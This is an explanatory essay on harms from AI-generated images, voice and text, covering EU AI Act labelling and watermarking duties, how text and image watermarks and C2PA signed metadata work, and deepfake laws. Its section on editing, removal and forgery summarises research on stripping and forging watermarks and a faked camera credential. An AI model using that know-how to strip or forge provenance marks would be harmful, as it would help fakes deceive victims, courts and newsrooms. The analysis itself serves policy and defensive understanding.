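# AI outputs that harm by what they show and AI outputs that harm by where they came from

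## What an output shows and where it came from

Generative AI systems produce images, sound, video and text on request, and some of these outputs do harm. Lawmakers have often responded with disclosure rules, assuming that people who know a picture is artificial can discount it. That assumption suits some outputs better than others. Suppose someone gives an AI system holiday photographs of a real woman, gets back a sexual image of her, and posts it stamped "AI-generated". The stamp is accurate but does little to reduce the harm to her. Now suppose a man answers the phone and hears a clone of his daughter's voice begging him to make a bank transfer within the hour, and he sends the money. A notice at the start of the call that the voice was AI-generated would have prevented the loss.

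The comparison suggests asking whether the harm would remain if the content stayed the same but everyone knew its true origin. If it would, the harm lies in what the output shows or says, and is content-defined. If the harm would disappear, it depended on a false belief about whether the output was real or who made it, and is provenance-defined. Provenance here means the origin of a file or message: whether a device recorded it or a system generated it, who did so, and how anyone changed it afterwards.

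The test applies to each harm separately, because a single output can cause several. Spivack (2024), in *Synthetic Content*, a review for the Future of Privacy Forum, pointed out that impersonation can harm both the person who loses money and the person whose identity the impostor used. The father loses nothing if he knows who is calling, but his daughter may still object that a stranger copied her voice, even if everyone is told it was a copy. The sexual image harms the woman it shows even when it carries its stamp. If it also circulates without the stamp and her employer takes it for a photograph, she suffers a second harm that the stamp would have prevented. This is defamation of the kind the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, in which fake content showing a compromising act erodes a person's reputation or career.

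There is some evidence that the woman is harmed even when people know the content is fake. In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) asked a representative sample of US adults to judge deepfake videos, some of which were labelled as fictional. The label did not reduce how wrong people found the pornographic videos, though it made the non-pornographic ones seem substantially less wrong. The study measured opinions about wrongness, not injury, but *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) reported concrete social harm, with women facing blame, moral judgement and sanctions even where people knew the content was fake. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, drew on a growing literature that treats making and circulating such images without consent as the central harm and deception as secondary. The *International AI Safety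 Report* (2025) likewise concluded that being able to identify intimate content as AI-generated does not necessarily prevent the harm.

The verdict on the phone call needs more care, because people do not always reason well from what they know. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed participants a deepfake in which a fictional local official admits to taking a bribe. Without any warning, 32 of 37 viewers judged him guilty based on the video. After a warning that this specific video was a deepfake, 16 of 34 still did. In an earlier experiment of the series, 28 of the 52 viewers who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it. The official and the deepfake were both part of a fictional story, so some viewers may have treated the confession as part of the plot, which Clark and Lewandowsky concede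 they cannot rule out. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two further experiments in which a specific warning also only partly reduced a video's effect on judgements of guilt.

So the test describes an ideal case, in which people learn the true origin and also give up whatever they had concluded from the false one. A harm can come entirely from a mistake about origin and still continue after a label corrects that mistake.

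### Four facts about an output

Provenance includes two separate facts: whether a camera or microphone recorded the thing or a system generated it, and who issued it. A gifted mimic with no software could empty the father's account. "Live human speech" would be a true description of the call, but he could still lose his money by relying on it, because he needs to know who is on the line. A chief executive who has lost her voice to illness might address her staff through a voice clone that she commissioned. The speech would be generated, but her staff would be right about who sent it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) made much the same distinction in *SynthID-Image*, an account of Google's hidden watermark for images. They argued that even a reliable detector of AI-generated content would usually leave a file's more specific origin unknown.

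Whether something is recorded or generated is also a matter of degree. A camera may apply AI to a photograph before saving it, and an editor can erase one passer-by from an otherwise unaltered picture of a street. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), the US standards agency's survey of technical methods, treats it as partly subjective when such a change becomes substantial.

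Two more facts matter, and neither can be determined from a file's content or origin. The first is consent. If the woman in the stamped image were a performer who had ordered it for her own website, the pixels and the origin would be the same, but there would be no victim. As NIST put it, consent "is not typically evident or decipherable from the image itself." So when a harm remains after everyone learns the origin, the test can rule out a false belief about origin as the cause, but it can't establish that the content alone was enough. For sexual images of adults, the harm requires both the content and the lack of consent.

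The second is truth, meaning whether the world is as the output says or shows. Suppose a chatbot writes that a named accountant went to prison for fraud. If readers believe it, even knowing that a chatbot wrote it, the accountant loses clients. Whether the accountant has a just complaint depends on whether there was a conviction. Truth and authenticity are easy to confuse because a recording is normally good evidence of what it shows. But a generated video could show a minister repeating, word for word, something she really said when no camera was running. A genuine recording can also mislead when someone takes it out of context, and NIST warned that technical checks of authenticity can even make such manipulation look trustworthy.

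That makes four facts: content, provenance (in its two parts), consent and truth. Anyone can inspect the content in the file, and provenance may leave evidence there. Somebody has to ask the person shown to establish consent, and check facts outside the file to establish truth.

### Rothman's taxonomy

Consent is central to the classification of deepfakes that the legal scholar Jennifer Rothman (2026) proposed for US law in *Reframing Deepfakes*. Rothman defines a deepfake as any picture, sound or performance that looks or sounds like a genuine recording of somebody but is not one. It need not fool anyone or be made with AI. Rothman classifies deepfakes by whether the person depicted authorized them and whether they deceive the public into taking them for authentic recordings.

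This gives four kinds of deepfake. *Unauthorized* deepfakes are the familiar kind, such as "Heart on My Sleeve", the 2023 song that imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd and that listeners took for a new release. *Authorized* deepfakes are made with the agreement of the person shown. In the video for "Houdini", for example, Eminem dances beside a younger digital copy of himself. *Deceptively-authorized* deepfakes have legal permission but not the knowing approval of the person whose face or voice they use. Rothman's example is the lawsuit *Lehrman v. Lovo*, in which two voice actors recorded samples for "research purposes only" and the company then offered clones of their voices to its customers. *Fictional* deepfakes, like the AI-generated "actor" Tilly Norwood, show nobody real, so nobody's consent is missing, but they can still deceive the public.

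Unauthorized deepfakes and deceptive deepfakes can harm different people. An unauthorized deepfake can injure the person shown whether or not it fools anybody, although Rothman grants that the scale of the harm may differ. A deceptive deepfake can injure the public even if the person shown agreed to take part. A deepfake that is both authorized and non-deceptive is presumptively harmless.

These questions match the test only in part. "Deceptive?" corresponds fairly well, though not exactly, to provenance. Viewers may know that a cookware advertisement is artificial and still wrongly suppose that the singer in it agreed to appear, in which case they are mistaken about consent. "Authorized?" does not correspond to content, because two advertisements could match frame for frame while the singer had signed a contract for only one of them. Authorized content can also do harm. If a politician approves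 a deepfake of himself slandering a neighbour, his approval settles Rothman's first question, but the deepfake still harms the neighbour.

Rothman leaves content out on purpose. In Rothman's view, sorting deepfakes by context, with one law for elections, another for pornography and a third for performers, has hidden the questions that matter and produced overlapping and sometimes conflicting statutes. That may be right about the statutes, but Kugler and Pace's results suggest that content also matters in its own right. Suppose two unauthorized videos are both labelled as fiction, and only one is sexual. Rothman's two questions have the same answers for both videos, but the survey's respondents counted the label in favour of the non-sexual one only. Rothman does accept that humiliation is sharper when a fake puts someone in pornography, which makes the harm depend partly on content.

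### What the tools take in and report

Six tools recur in proposals for dealing with harmful outputs, but official documents use their names loosely, so the terms need defining first. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, read 49 bills, laws and other policy documents from the US and the EU and found that "watermarking" sometimes meant a hidden mark, sometimes both hidden and visible marks, and sometimes every method of tracing where content came from.

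A label is a notice that people can see or hear. It conveys what a creator, platform or program has already decided to tell the audience, and doesn't detect anything in the file. NIST cites a distinction between labels about process, such as "AI-generated", and labels about impact, such as "deceptive". The stamp on the woman's image is a process label, but her complaint wasn't about how the image was made.

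A watermark here means a hidden statistical signal that a generator's operator puts into pixels, sound or words as they are generated. Matching software can then check a file for the signal. Some watermarks also carry a short string of bits that can identify, for example, the model that made the file. Gowal and colleagues reported that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames in this way. A positive result is evidence that a particular company's system produced the file, but a negative result is much weaker evidence of origin because photographs and pictures from other companies' unmarked generators also lack the signal.

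Signed metadata is a record of a file's origin and edits that accompanies the content. A camera, an editing program or an AI service attaches the record and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. The best-known example is Content Credentials, from the industry standard C2PA. Checking software uses the file, the record and a matching public key to determine who signed and whether anything has changed since. It can't determine whether the record was accurate when signed, because a signature shows only that the signer vouched for the record, and a signer can be mistaken or dishonest. The record is also easy to lose, and platforms often strip it by accident.

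A detector examines the file alone, without a mark or record of its origin, and looks for traces that generation or editing tends to leave, such as odd pixel statistics, shadows that do not match the light, or speech without breaths. It outputs a score, usually read as the probability that the file is synthetic, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which to act. Most detectors try to tell only whether a file was recorded or generated, but some also try to infer which tool made it.

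Output classifiers act earlier than detectors, inside the AI system, before the user sees the result. The classifier checks whether the image or text belongs to a forbidden category, and the system then returns it or blocks it. Everything the classifier checks has just come out of the generator, so its provenance is known, but consent is still hard to determine. Current classifiers find clear nudity comparatively easily, but, as NIST observed, a good deal of adult nudity is consensual or shows nobody real. An operator can avoid having to establish consent by blocking every sexual image of an identifiable person.

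Hash matching software computes a digital fingerprint of a file and compares it with a list of fingerprints from files that people have already identified as illegal or reported. A cryptographic fingerprint changes with the slightest edit, whereas a perceptual one is designed to stay similar after cropping or compression. The result is only a match or no match, and a new image has no match because its fingerprint isn't on the list yet. But the list can also record a refusal of consent, which the file itself doesn't contain. If a woman reports an image of herself, every platform that uses the list can learn of her refusal from a later match, whether the image came from a camera or a generator.

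### When a signal is worth having

An accurate signal can still be useless, because a signal has value for a decision only if some reading of it would change the decision. Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the payoff of action *a* when the facts are *s*. Without the signal, the highest expected payoff is max*ₐ* E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]. Someone who sees a reading *x* before choosing the best action can expect E*ₓ*[max*ₐ* E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *x*]]. The value of the signal is the second quantity minus the first, which is zero if the same action is best for every reading. NIST makes a practical version of this point about detectors, noting that it is hard to say whether a given accuracy is sufficient without knowing what decisions the output will inform.

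Suppose a platform holds 1,000 sexual images and already knows that the people in them did not consent. AI systems generated 700 of the images and cameras recorded 300. The platform's rule is to remove all non-consensual sexual images, whatever their origin. A detector that perfectly separated the AI-generated images from the recorded ones would not help with this decision, because the platform would remove all 1,000 either way.

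If the platform instead removed only generated images, the detector would be enough to decide every case. But that rule would be worse, because the 300 recorded images would stay up.

The example also assumes that the platform knows whether the subjects consented, which it often will not. An image's origin can then be a clue. Suppose, for illustration, that the 1,000 images are mixed with 9,000 consensual ones, of which only 100 are generated. An image picked at random has a 10 percent chance of being non-consensual. If the detector labels it "generated", the chance rises to 700 in 800, or 87.5 percent. If the detector labels it "recorded", the chance falls to 300 in 9,200, or a little over 3 percent. A platform short of reviewers would do well to start with the 800 labeled "generated". But if it removed images based on the label alone, it would take down 100 consensual images and leave up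 300 non-consensual ones. With other proportions, the clue could be worthless.

Removal is only one of several decisions. An investigator who finds an image of abuse has to decide whether to search for the person in it. If the image is a recording, there is a real person to find. A generated image may also show a real person, so knowing that an image was generated does not settle whether to search, but it can change where the search begins. NIST lists greater difficulty in identifying victims among the effects of photorealistic AI-generated abuse images.

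Police or a platform may also want to find whoever made the image. A watermark's payload or a signed record can narrow the search to one service and perhaps one account. Spivack noted that easier tracing is meant to deter people from making such images. A result that shows only that the image was generated helps less, because it doesn't point to anyone in particular.

Provenance also matters as evidence. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, uncertainty over provenance shifts part of the burden of proof onto victims, who may have to show that an image is false while they track down copies across sites. A reliable finding that a picture was generated would help a woman who tells an employer or a court that she never posed for it, even if the platform would have removed the picture without that finding.

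## The EU duty to mark AI output

Showing that an AI system made a picture is easiest if the system left a mark in it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required most companies that offer generative AI to build in such marks. It also requires organisations that publish deepfakes to label them. These marks and labels identify content as AI-made, but they don't indicate whether the person shown agreed to it or whether it is true.

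A duty to mark AI output suits the risks lawmakers had in mind. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list these as impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud, which nearly always work by making someone believe something false. The Commission approved the text on 20 July 2026 (final version C/2026/6005). The text guides national authorities but doesn't bind the courts.

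### Marks from providers, labels from deployers

The first duty falls on providers, meaning those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name. Article 50(2) requires them to ensure that the system's images, video, audio and text carry a mark that software can read. They must also give people a way to check for the mark.

The Commission limits this duty to one of the two parts of provenance. Marking focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content", and providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. A mark that fully satisfies the law could therefore show that the voice on the father's phone was synthetic, but not who was calling.

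A father who receives an AI-generated call might never learn that it carries a hidden mark. The Act requires that people receive the information no later than when they first encounter the content. For hidden marks, the Commission takes this to mean when somebody decides to verify a file and opens the detection tool. A father who suspects nothing won't open the tool. The mark protects him only if his phone company or an app on his phone checks the call for him, and Article 50 doesn't require either to do so.

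The second duty falls on deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. Under Article 50(4), they must disclose that a deepfake is AI-generated or manipulated. The audience must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special software, so a provider's hidden mark is not enough. The same duty applies to AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it (a superficial grammar check doesn't count) and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

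The Act defines deepfakes broadly, as AI-made images, audio and video that resemble something "existing", such as a person, an object or an event, and that somebody could wrongly take for genuine or accurate. The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic avatar of nobody in particular can qualify, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. A generated advertisement qualifies if it makes the product look better than it is. Content can qualify even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone.

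Under Article 50, an output's content and truth matter only in deciding whether it needs a label. A deployer has to consider what a video shows and whether its likely audience would take it for genuine or accurate. If the duty applies, the label has to disclose only the video's artificial origin. One of the Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on the year's results. That video needs the same label whether or not the chief executive commissioned it, and whatever the results were.

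The Commission states that a label does not make unlawful content lawful. If someone reports a labelled deepfake as possible child sexual abuse material, the platform should assess it under criminal law and disregard the label. EU lawmakers added a separate ban on AI systems that make sexual images of adults without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

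### Exceptions, dates and fines

Providers need not mark output when their system only assists with standard editing, when it does not substantially alter what the user put in, or when the law authorises its use against crime. The first two exceptions depend largely on whether the edit changes the meaning. In the European Commission's examples, a tool can remove red-eye, reduce noise, translate a text or colour a black-and-white photograph without marking the output. It must mark the output if it replaces a face, summarises an article or synthesises realistic speech in a particular person's voice.

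Whether an edit must be marked could depend on the picture. Erasing a passer-by from a holiday picture changes little, but erasing someone from a photograph of who attended a meeting could make the record false. The Commission also exempts custom voices that only convey a disabled person's own words. A chief executive who has lost her voice and types her speeches would probably qualify, although the software clones her voice just as a fraudster's would.

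The marking duty does not apply to some kinds of output, such as source code, single words and captions, and messages that pass only between machines. Deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works still need a label, but the label can be something that doesn't spoil the work, such as a line in the end credits.

The gaps that matter most for harm concern who must label AI output. Someone who uses an image generator for purely personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer and has no duty to label the result, though the provider must still mark it. Platforms that only pass on other people's content are not deployers either, and the Commission can only encourage them to preserve the marks. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, does require the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, and it lists prominent markings on deceptive media as one possible measure.

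Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking, but deployers had no grace period for labels. Content generated before August doesn't need to be marked or labeled retroactively, so many unmarked AI images remain lawfully in circulation. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

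### Why the Code asks for more than one mark

Article 50 requires marks and their detection tools to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as this is technically feasible, but it does not prescribe techniques. Reliability concerns accuracy under normal conditions, and robustness concerns accuracy after common alterations and deliberate attacks. Interoperability means that marks and detection tools from different companies work together.

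The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out the techniques. Independent experts drafted it, and the final version appeared on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026), and 103 of them had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Signing does not prove compliance, but regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, while other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate.

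For most content, the Code requires at least two layers: signed metadata and a hidden watermark. According to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), the drafters chose this approach because no single technique yet meets all four requirements for content that might spread online. Signed metadata is precise but easy to lose. A watermark is harder to lose, but it holds little information and software has to infer its presence statistically.

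Suppose that signed metadata survives 20 percent of the time as a file is shared, and the watermark survives 75 percent of the time. If the two fail independently, at least one survives in 1 − (0.8 × 0.25) = 80 percent of cases, only 5 percentage points more than with the watermark alone. Even that is optimistic. Accidents may well destroy one mark and spare the other, but someone who sets out to hide a picture's origin will try to remove both.

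The Code makes an exception for plain text and accepts a single layer, because words copied out of a chat window cannot carry metadata. Providers may also restrict the detection tool to verified experts, because text watermarks are less reliable, especially in short passages. Providers can add fingerprints or logs of what their systems produced, but these can't replace the required layers.

The Code also requires signatories to help preserve marks and make them detectable. They must retain existing metadata where they can when a marked file passes through their systems, and their terms of use must forbid users from removing marks. Detection should normally be free. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, pointed out that a fact-checker currently has to upload an image to each company's checking service in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must either have a common way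 of sending a query to the right detector or put a public signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use.

### A watermark in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, then picks one partly at random. A watermark uses this randomness. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known scheme.

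1. Before each new token, the software combines the preceding token with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The green list contains a fixed share γ of all tokens. The split looks random to anyone without the key, and it changes from one position to the next.
2. The software slightly raises the probability of every green token. The model then picks as usual. If one red token is far better than the alternatives, it will still usually win.
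3. To test a text later, someone with the key reconstructs the lists and counts how many of the *T* tokens are green. Call that count *g*.

A person who has never seen the lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The expected number is γ*T*, and the standard deviation is √(*T*γ(1−γ)). The test statistic measures how far the count exceeds expectation, in standard deviations:

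z = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1−γ))

If half the vocabulary is green at each step, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens will contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A passage with 130 green tokens has z = 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would reach that by chance.

The mark is harder to detect in short passages. A 40-token passage with the same 65 percent share of green tokens has 26 of them, compared with the 20 expected by chance, and z is only 1.9. About 4 percent of unmarked passages would score at least that high, so a teacher or editor who acted on that score would accuse many innocent writers. If the share of green tokens stays constant, z grows with the square root of the length, so doubling the score takes four times as much text.

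Rewriting weakens the signal too. If somebody replaces half of the 200 tokens, about half of the new words will be green by chance, and the expected count drops from 130 to 115. That gives a z of about 2.1, which roughly 2 percent of unmarked texts would reach. The loss is usually greater in practice, because each replaced word also changes the green list for the next word. Some texts carry little signal even before editing. A model reciting a statute has hardly any choice of words, so favoring the green tokens changes little.

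Even a perfect score would settle only the origin of a text, not whether it is true.

### Watermarks in images

Images leave more room for a hidden mark than text does, because software can change thousands of pixels slightly without anyone noticing. Google's SynthID-Image, described by Gowal and colleagues, adds the mark after the generator has finished, so the same software can work with different generators. Watermarks of this type commonly use two neural networks trained together, one to make faint changes across the picture and the other to find them. During training, software crops, compresses or otherwise damages the marked picture before passing it to the second network, which learns to detect the mark despite the damage.

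Other designs add the mark during generation. *Semantic Watermarking for Malicious Image Manipulation Detection* (Kim, Baek and Park, 2026) lists several, including Tree-Ring, which places a pattern in the random noise an image generator starts from, and Stable Signature, which adjusts the generator's last stage so that every picture it produces carries a signature.

Many of these marks carry a string of bits, and the arithmetic from the text example applies to them too. Suppose a company hides the same known string of 100 bits in every picture. An unmarked picture will match about 50 of them by chance, with a standard deviation of 5. Kim and colleagues treated 5 to 30 wrong bits out of 100 as the realistic range after edits with InstructPix2Pix, an AI editor that changes a picture on written instructions. With 30 wrong bits, 70 still match, which gives a z of 4. Only about one unmarked picture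 in 25,000 would match at least 70 bits.

That is good enough to tell whether the company's system made a picture, but much less good for finding out which user made it. If the company gave each of a million accounts its own string and compared the damaged mark with all of them, about 40 wrong accounts would match at least 70 bits by chance. The true account might still match best, but most of the margin over chance matches that made the first answer reliable would be gone. Investigators who want to trace a picture to an account therefore need a better-preserved mark than a platform that only wants to label it as AI-generated.

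### How signed metadata works

The Code does not name a product for its other layer, but IPTC concluded that only C2PA, the standard behind Content Credentials, meets the criteria. A camera, editing program or AI service that follows the standard first records statements about the file, such as that an AI model generated it. It computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the image data and adds that to the record. Then it signs the record with its secret key and attaches a certificate, in which a recognised authority vouches that the matching public key belongs to a particular company. A separate time server can confirm the time of signing.

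Anyone can then check the file with software that recomputes the image's fingerprint, compares it with the one in the record, and uses the public key to test the signature. The fingerprints will differ if even one pixel has changed, and the signature will fail if somebody has changed "generated" to "photographed" in the record. The software also checks whether the certificate comes from a trusted authority, since a forger can sign with his own key.

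Legitimate edits also break the match, so an editing program that follows the standard writes a second record that includes the first, then signs the whole. A reader can then trace the picture through several edits back to its source. A program that doesn't follow the standard may discard the record or leave one that no longer fits. The standard partly remedies this by letting checking software use a watermark in the pixels to find a stored copy of the lost record.

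A damaged watermark can still give a probable answer about whether AI made the content, while a signature is either valid or not. But nobody can forge a sound signature without the secret key, and watermarks have no comparably strong protection against forgery. The test results reflect this difference.

### Editing, removal and forgery

Good watermarks survive ordinary handling fairly well. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version of Google's image watermark for outside partners, against other published watermarks that software adds after an image is generated. They reported that SynthID-O had state-of-the-art robustness to common image changes.

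Signed metadata does worse in everyday use, mostly because of how platforms handle it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, even though no one had tried to hide its origin.

Deliberate removal is a harder test. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) attacked a range of published image watermarks and cut the detection rate of even the most resistant one to 43 percent. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) reports removing 95.7 percent of the marks with negligible damage to the pictures. These rates do not cover every commercial system, and most people who post a fake will lack the skill or patience of a research team. But skilled people write software that others can use, so later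 removals can be much easier than the first.

Forging a watermark has received less public attention than removing one, though its effects may be worse. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2025) used a single watermarked image to transfer an image generator's watermark onto pictures the generator had not made, including real ones. If a minister's friends can add such a watermark to a genuine photograph of the minister accepting an envelope of cash, official detection tools will report that the photograph is AI-generated.

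Forged camera records mislead in the opposite direction. In September 2025 a photographer got a Nikon Z6III to issue valid C2PA credentials for a picture it had not taken. The cryptography worked as designed, but the signed record was false. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates.

Given these results, a court or newsroom can treat a detected mark as strong evidence if nobody had reason to forge it. When a picture could end a career, somebody may have a reason to forge the mark, so the detection needs other evidence to support it, such as the original file or a witness.

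### What a missing mark shows

Most files that people check will have no readable mark. How strongly a missing mark suggests that a file is genuine depends on what share of fakes carry one.

Suppose that 60 percent of fakes come from generators that mark their output, and that 80 percent of those marks are still readable when somebody checks. Then 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent of fakes carry a readable mark, and 52 percent do not. Now take a picture that an editor thinks has a 10 percent chance of being fake. The tool finds no mark. If genuine pictures never carry one, Bayes' rule gives

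P(fake | no mark) = (0.10 × 0.52) / (0.10 × 0.52 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.055

The check lowers the suspicion from 10 percent to about 5.5 percent. An editor who was unwilling to print the picture before the check has little reason to print it now.

A positive reading is far more informative than a negative one. Suppose the tool wrongly finds a mark in one out of 10,000 genuine pictures. If it finds a mark in the editor's picture, the chance that the picture is fake rises from 10 percent to about 99.8 percent, assuming the mark was not forged.

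The table shows how the value of a missing mark changes with the two assumptions. All the figures are illustrative.

| Fakes from marking generators | Marks still readable | Fakes with a readable mark | A 10% suspicion after finding no mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 48% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 2.2% |
| 60% | 20% | 12% | 8.9% |
| 20% | 80% | 16% | 8.5% |

The second row is roughly what Article 50 could achieve if every generator in the world complied. A missing mark still wouldn't prove that a picture was not AI-generated, because one in five marks would have been lost after the picture was made. The last row is probably closer to the truth for fakes meant to deceive, since somebody planning a fraud can choose a generator that leaves no mark, such as an openly available model with the marking step switched off. Under the new law, the share of all AI images that carry marks could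 rise steadily while the share of malicious AI images that carry them barely changed.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to camera signatures. As long as few cameras sign their pictures, a photograph without a signed record is normal, and its owner shouldn't have to explain why it lacks one.

### Recording what an image originally showed

All the marks described so far indicate an output's origin. Kim and colleagues proposed a watermark that also records roughly what an image showed when it was marked. If someone later edits violent or sexual material into the image, software can compare that record with what the image now shows.

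The scheme uses CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of 512 numbers so that images with similar subjects get similar lists. A second network compresses the list to 100 numbers and keeps only the sign of each, which gives 100 bits. An existing watermarking method, VINE, hides those bits in the pixels. To check the image later, the software reads the bits, reconstructs an approximation of the original list and compares it with CLIP's list for the current image. Another network estimates whether the image has moved towards the normal, violent or sexual category.

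A hundred bits cannot hold much meaning. Kim and colleagues worked with 8,000 images, half of them ordinary news pictures and the rest violent or sexual, and kept a fifth for testing. They measured how closely the reconstructed list matched the original on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With no damage to the bits, the average was 0.83. Sexual images averaged highest, at 0.88, and ordinary ones lowest, at 0.79, with the worst ordinary image at 0.51. This is a drawback because an accurate record matters most for ordinary images that somebody later turns into something else. To help the system cope with damage, they trained it on bits flipped at random. With 5 to 30 wrong bits, it reconstructed the original meaning better than the methods they compared it with.

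If somebody turned a woman's holiday photographs into a sexual image, an output classifier could recognise the result as sexual, and an ordinary watermark might show which system had made it. If her phone had put a semantic watermark in the photographs and it survived the edit, a checker could also see that the picture had started out as an ordinary scene. That would be useful evidence that she had never posed for the sexual image, but it would not show whether she had agreed to the edit.

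The approach also works only if the original was marked and its pixels survive in the fake. A system that learned her face and generated an entirely new picture might carry over none of the watermark. Someone must add the watermark when the photograph is taken or first shared. Article 50 does not require this for her holiday photographs, because its marking duty covers only what AI systems generate or alter.

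## Laws against sexual deepfakes of adults

A labelling law does little to help a woman who finds a sexual image of herself online that is labelled as AI-generated, because whoever posted it has already complied with that law. Whether he committed a crime or owes her damages depends on statutes about sexual images. Many of those statutes use terms that imply deception, such as "forgery" and "indistinguishable". Some of them, if read literally, could let him escape liability because he labelled the image.

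### Whether an "AI-generated" stamp is a defence

The main U.S. federal law is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Laws in Texas, California, and England and Wales are worded differently.

| Law | Conduct it covers | How it describes the image |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, 2025 | Publishing online | "Indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" to a reasonable person who views it as a whole |
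| Texas Penal Code, section 21.165, as enacted in 2023 | Producing or distributing a video | "Created with the intent to deceive", and appearing to show a real person doing something that never happened |
| California Civil Code, section 1708.86 | Disclosing sexual material | A realistic depiction of nudity or sexual conduct |
| Sexual Offences Act 2003, section 66E (England and Wales) | Creating the image | Appears to be a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state |

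The federal Act calls a fake that meets its test a "digital forgery". To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must show that he published it knowingly and without her consent. They must also show that she had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting, that it is not a matter of public concern, and that he meant to harm her or did harm her. Psychological harm is enough. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

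The federal offence has no rule about disclaimers, so whether an "AI-generated" stamp takes a fake outside the offence depends on the phrase "viewed as a whole". A defendant can argue that the stamp is part of the whole, and that no reasonable person would confuse a picture marked that way with a photograph. American courts also tend to read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. A prosecutor can answer that anybody can put the same stamp on a real photograph, and that someone who saw the two side by side couldn't tell which was which, so in that sense they remain indistinguishable. The prosecutor's reading fits the rest of the offence better, since a picture can cause psychological harm without fooling anyone. On either reading, the offence doesn't cover a fake clumsy enough to be told apart from a real photograph.

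A label matters much more under the Texas wording, because someone who labels a video as artificial while making it has good evidence that he never meant to deceive. The intent must also exist when the video is created. If one man makes a labelled video as a joke and another crops out the label and posts it as real, nobody created the video in order to deceive, so the second man may have distributed nothing that the section covers. Texas amended the section in 2025, so the 2023 text is a better guide to how such a phrase works than to current Texas law.

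California's 2019 civil law lets the person depicted in a sexual deepfake sue without showing that it deceived anyone. The law also rules out a defence based on a disclaimer that she did not authorise the material or take part in making it. A separate California crime, added in 2024, does depend on whether a reasonable person would believe the image is authentic. A stamp marking the image as fake could therefore be irrelevant to a lawsuit but useful to the defence in a prosecution.

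In England and Wales, section 66E, in force since February 2026, makes it an offence to intentionally create a sexual deepfake of another adult without her consent and without reasonably believing that she consents. The offence is complete once the image is created, even if the creator never publishes it and intends no harm, so labelling it as fake afterwards makes no difference. If the software adds the label as it makes the image, the creator could argue that the result does not appear to be a photograph, as the section requires. But that wording more naturally describes how the picture looks than any label on it. A cartoon of the same woman would fall outside the section.

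### Sobel on false fact and outrage

*A Real Account of Deep Fakes* (Sobel, 2026) argues that the language of forgery misdescribes what legislators were trying to stop. The typical American statute reads as if the wrong were a false claim of fact, yet it also covers images that reasonable observers can easily tell from recordings. According to Jacob Noti-Victor's 2025 summary of Sobel's survey in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, state and federal laws typically required a photorealistic depiction of an identifiable person but not an intent to deceive or harm, and distributors couldn't avoid liability with a disclaimer. At least 26 states had penalties for such images by then. The federal crime is narrower because it requires harm or an intent to cause it.

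Sobel then looked for an existing legal wrong that matches these laws. Defamation requires a false statement presented as fact, so a disclaimer usually defeats it. Some privacy claims require the disclosure of a true fact, which a fake does not contain. "False light", a claim against offensive misrepresentation, also requires falsity. The right of publicity mostly covers commercial uses of a person's identity. Appropriation, the use of someone's likeness without permission, comes closest, though courts generally require that the user gained some advantage from it. Sobel concluded that deepfake laws address a kind of appropriation, limited to the most offensive uses, which are both pornographic and visually realistic.

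The argument depends on the difference between recording an event and depicting one. A leaked photograph shows viewers something that happened in a bedroom, while a stamped deepfake, like a drawing, shows only what somebody chose to depict. So a good reason to ban the photograph may not be a good reason to ban the deepfake.

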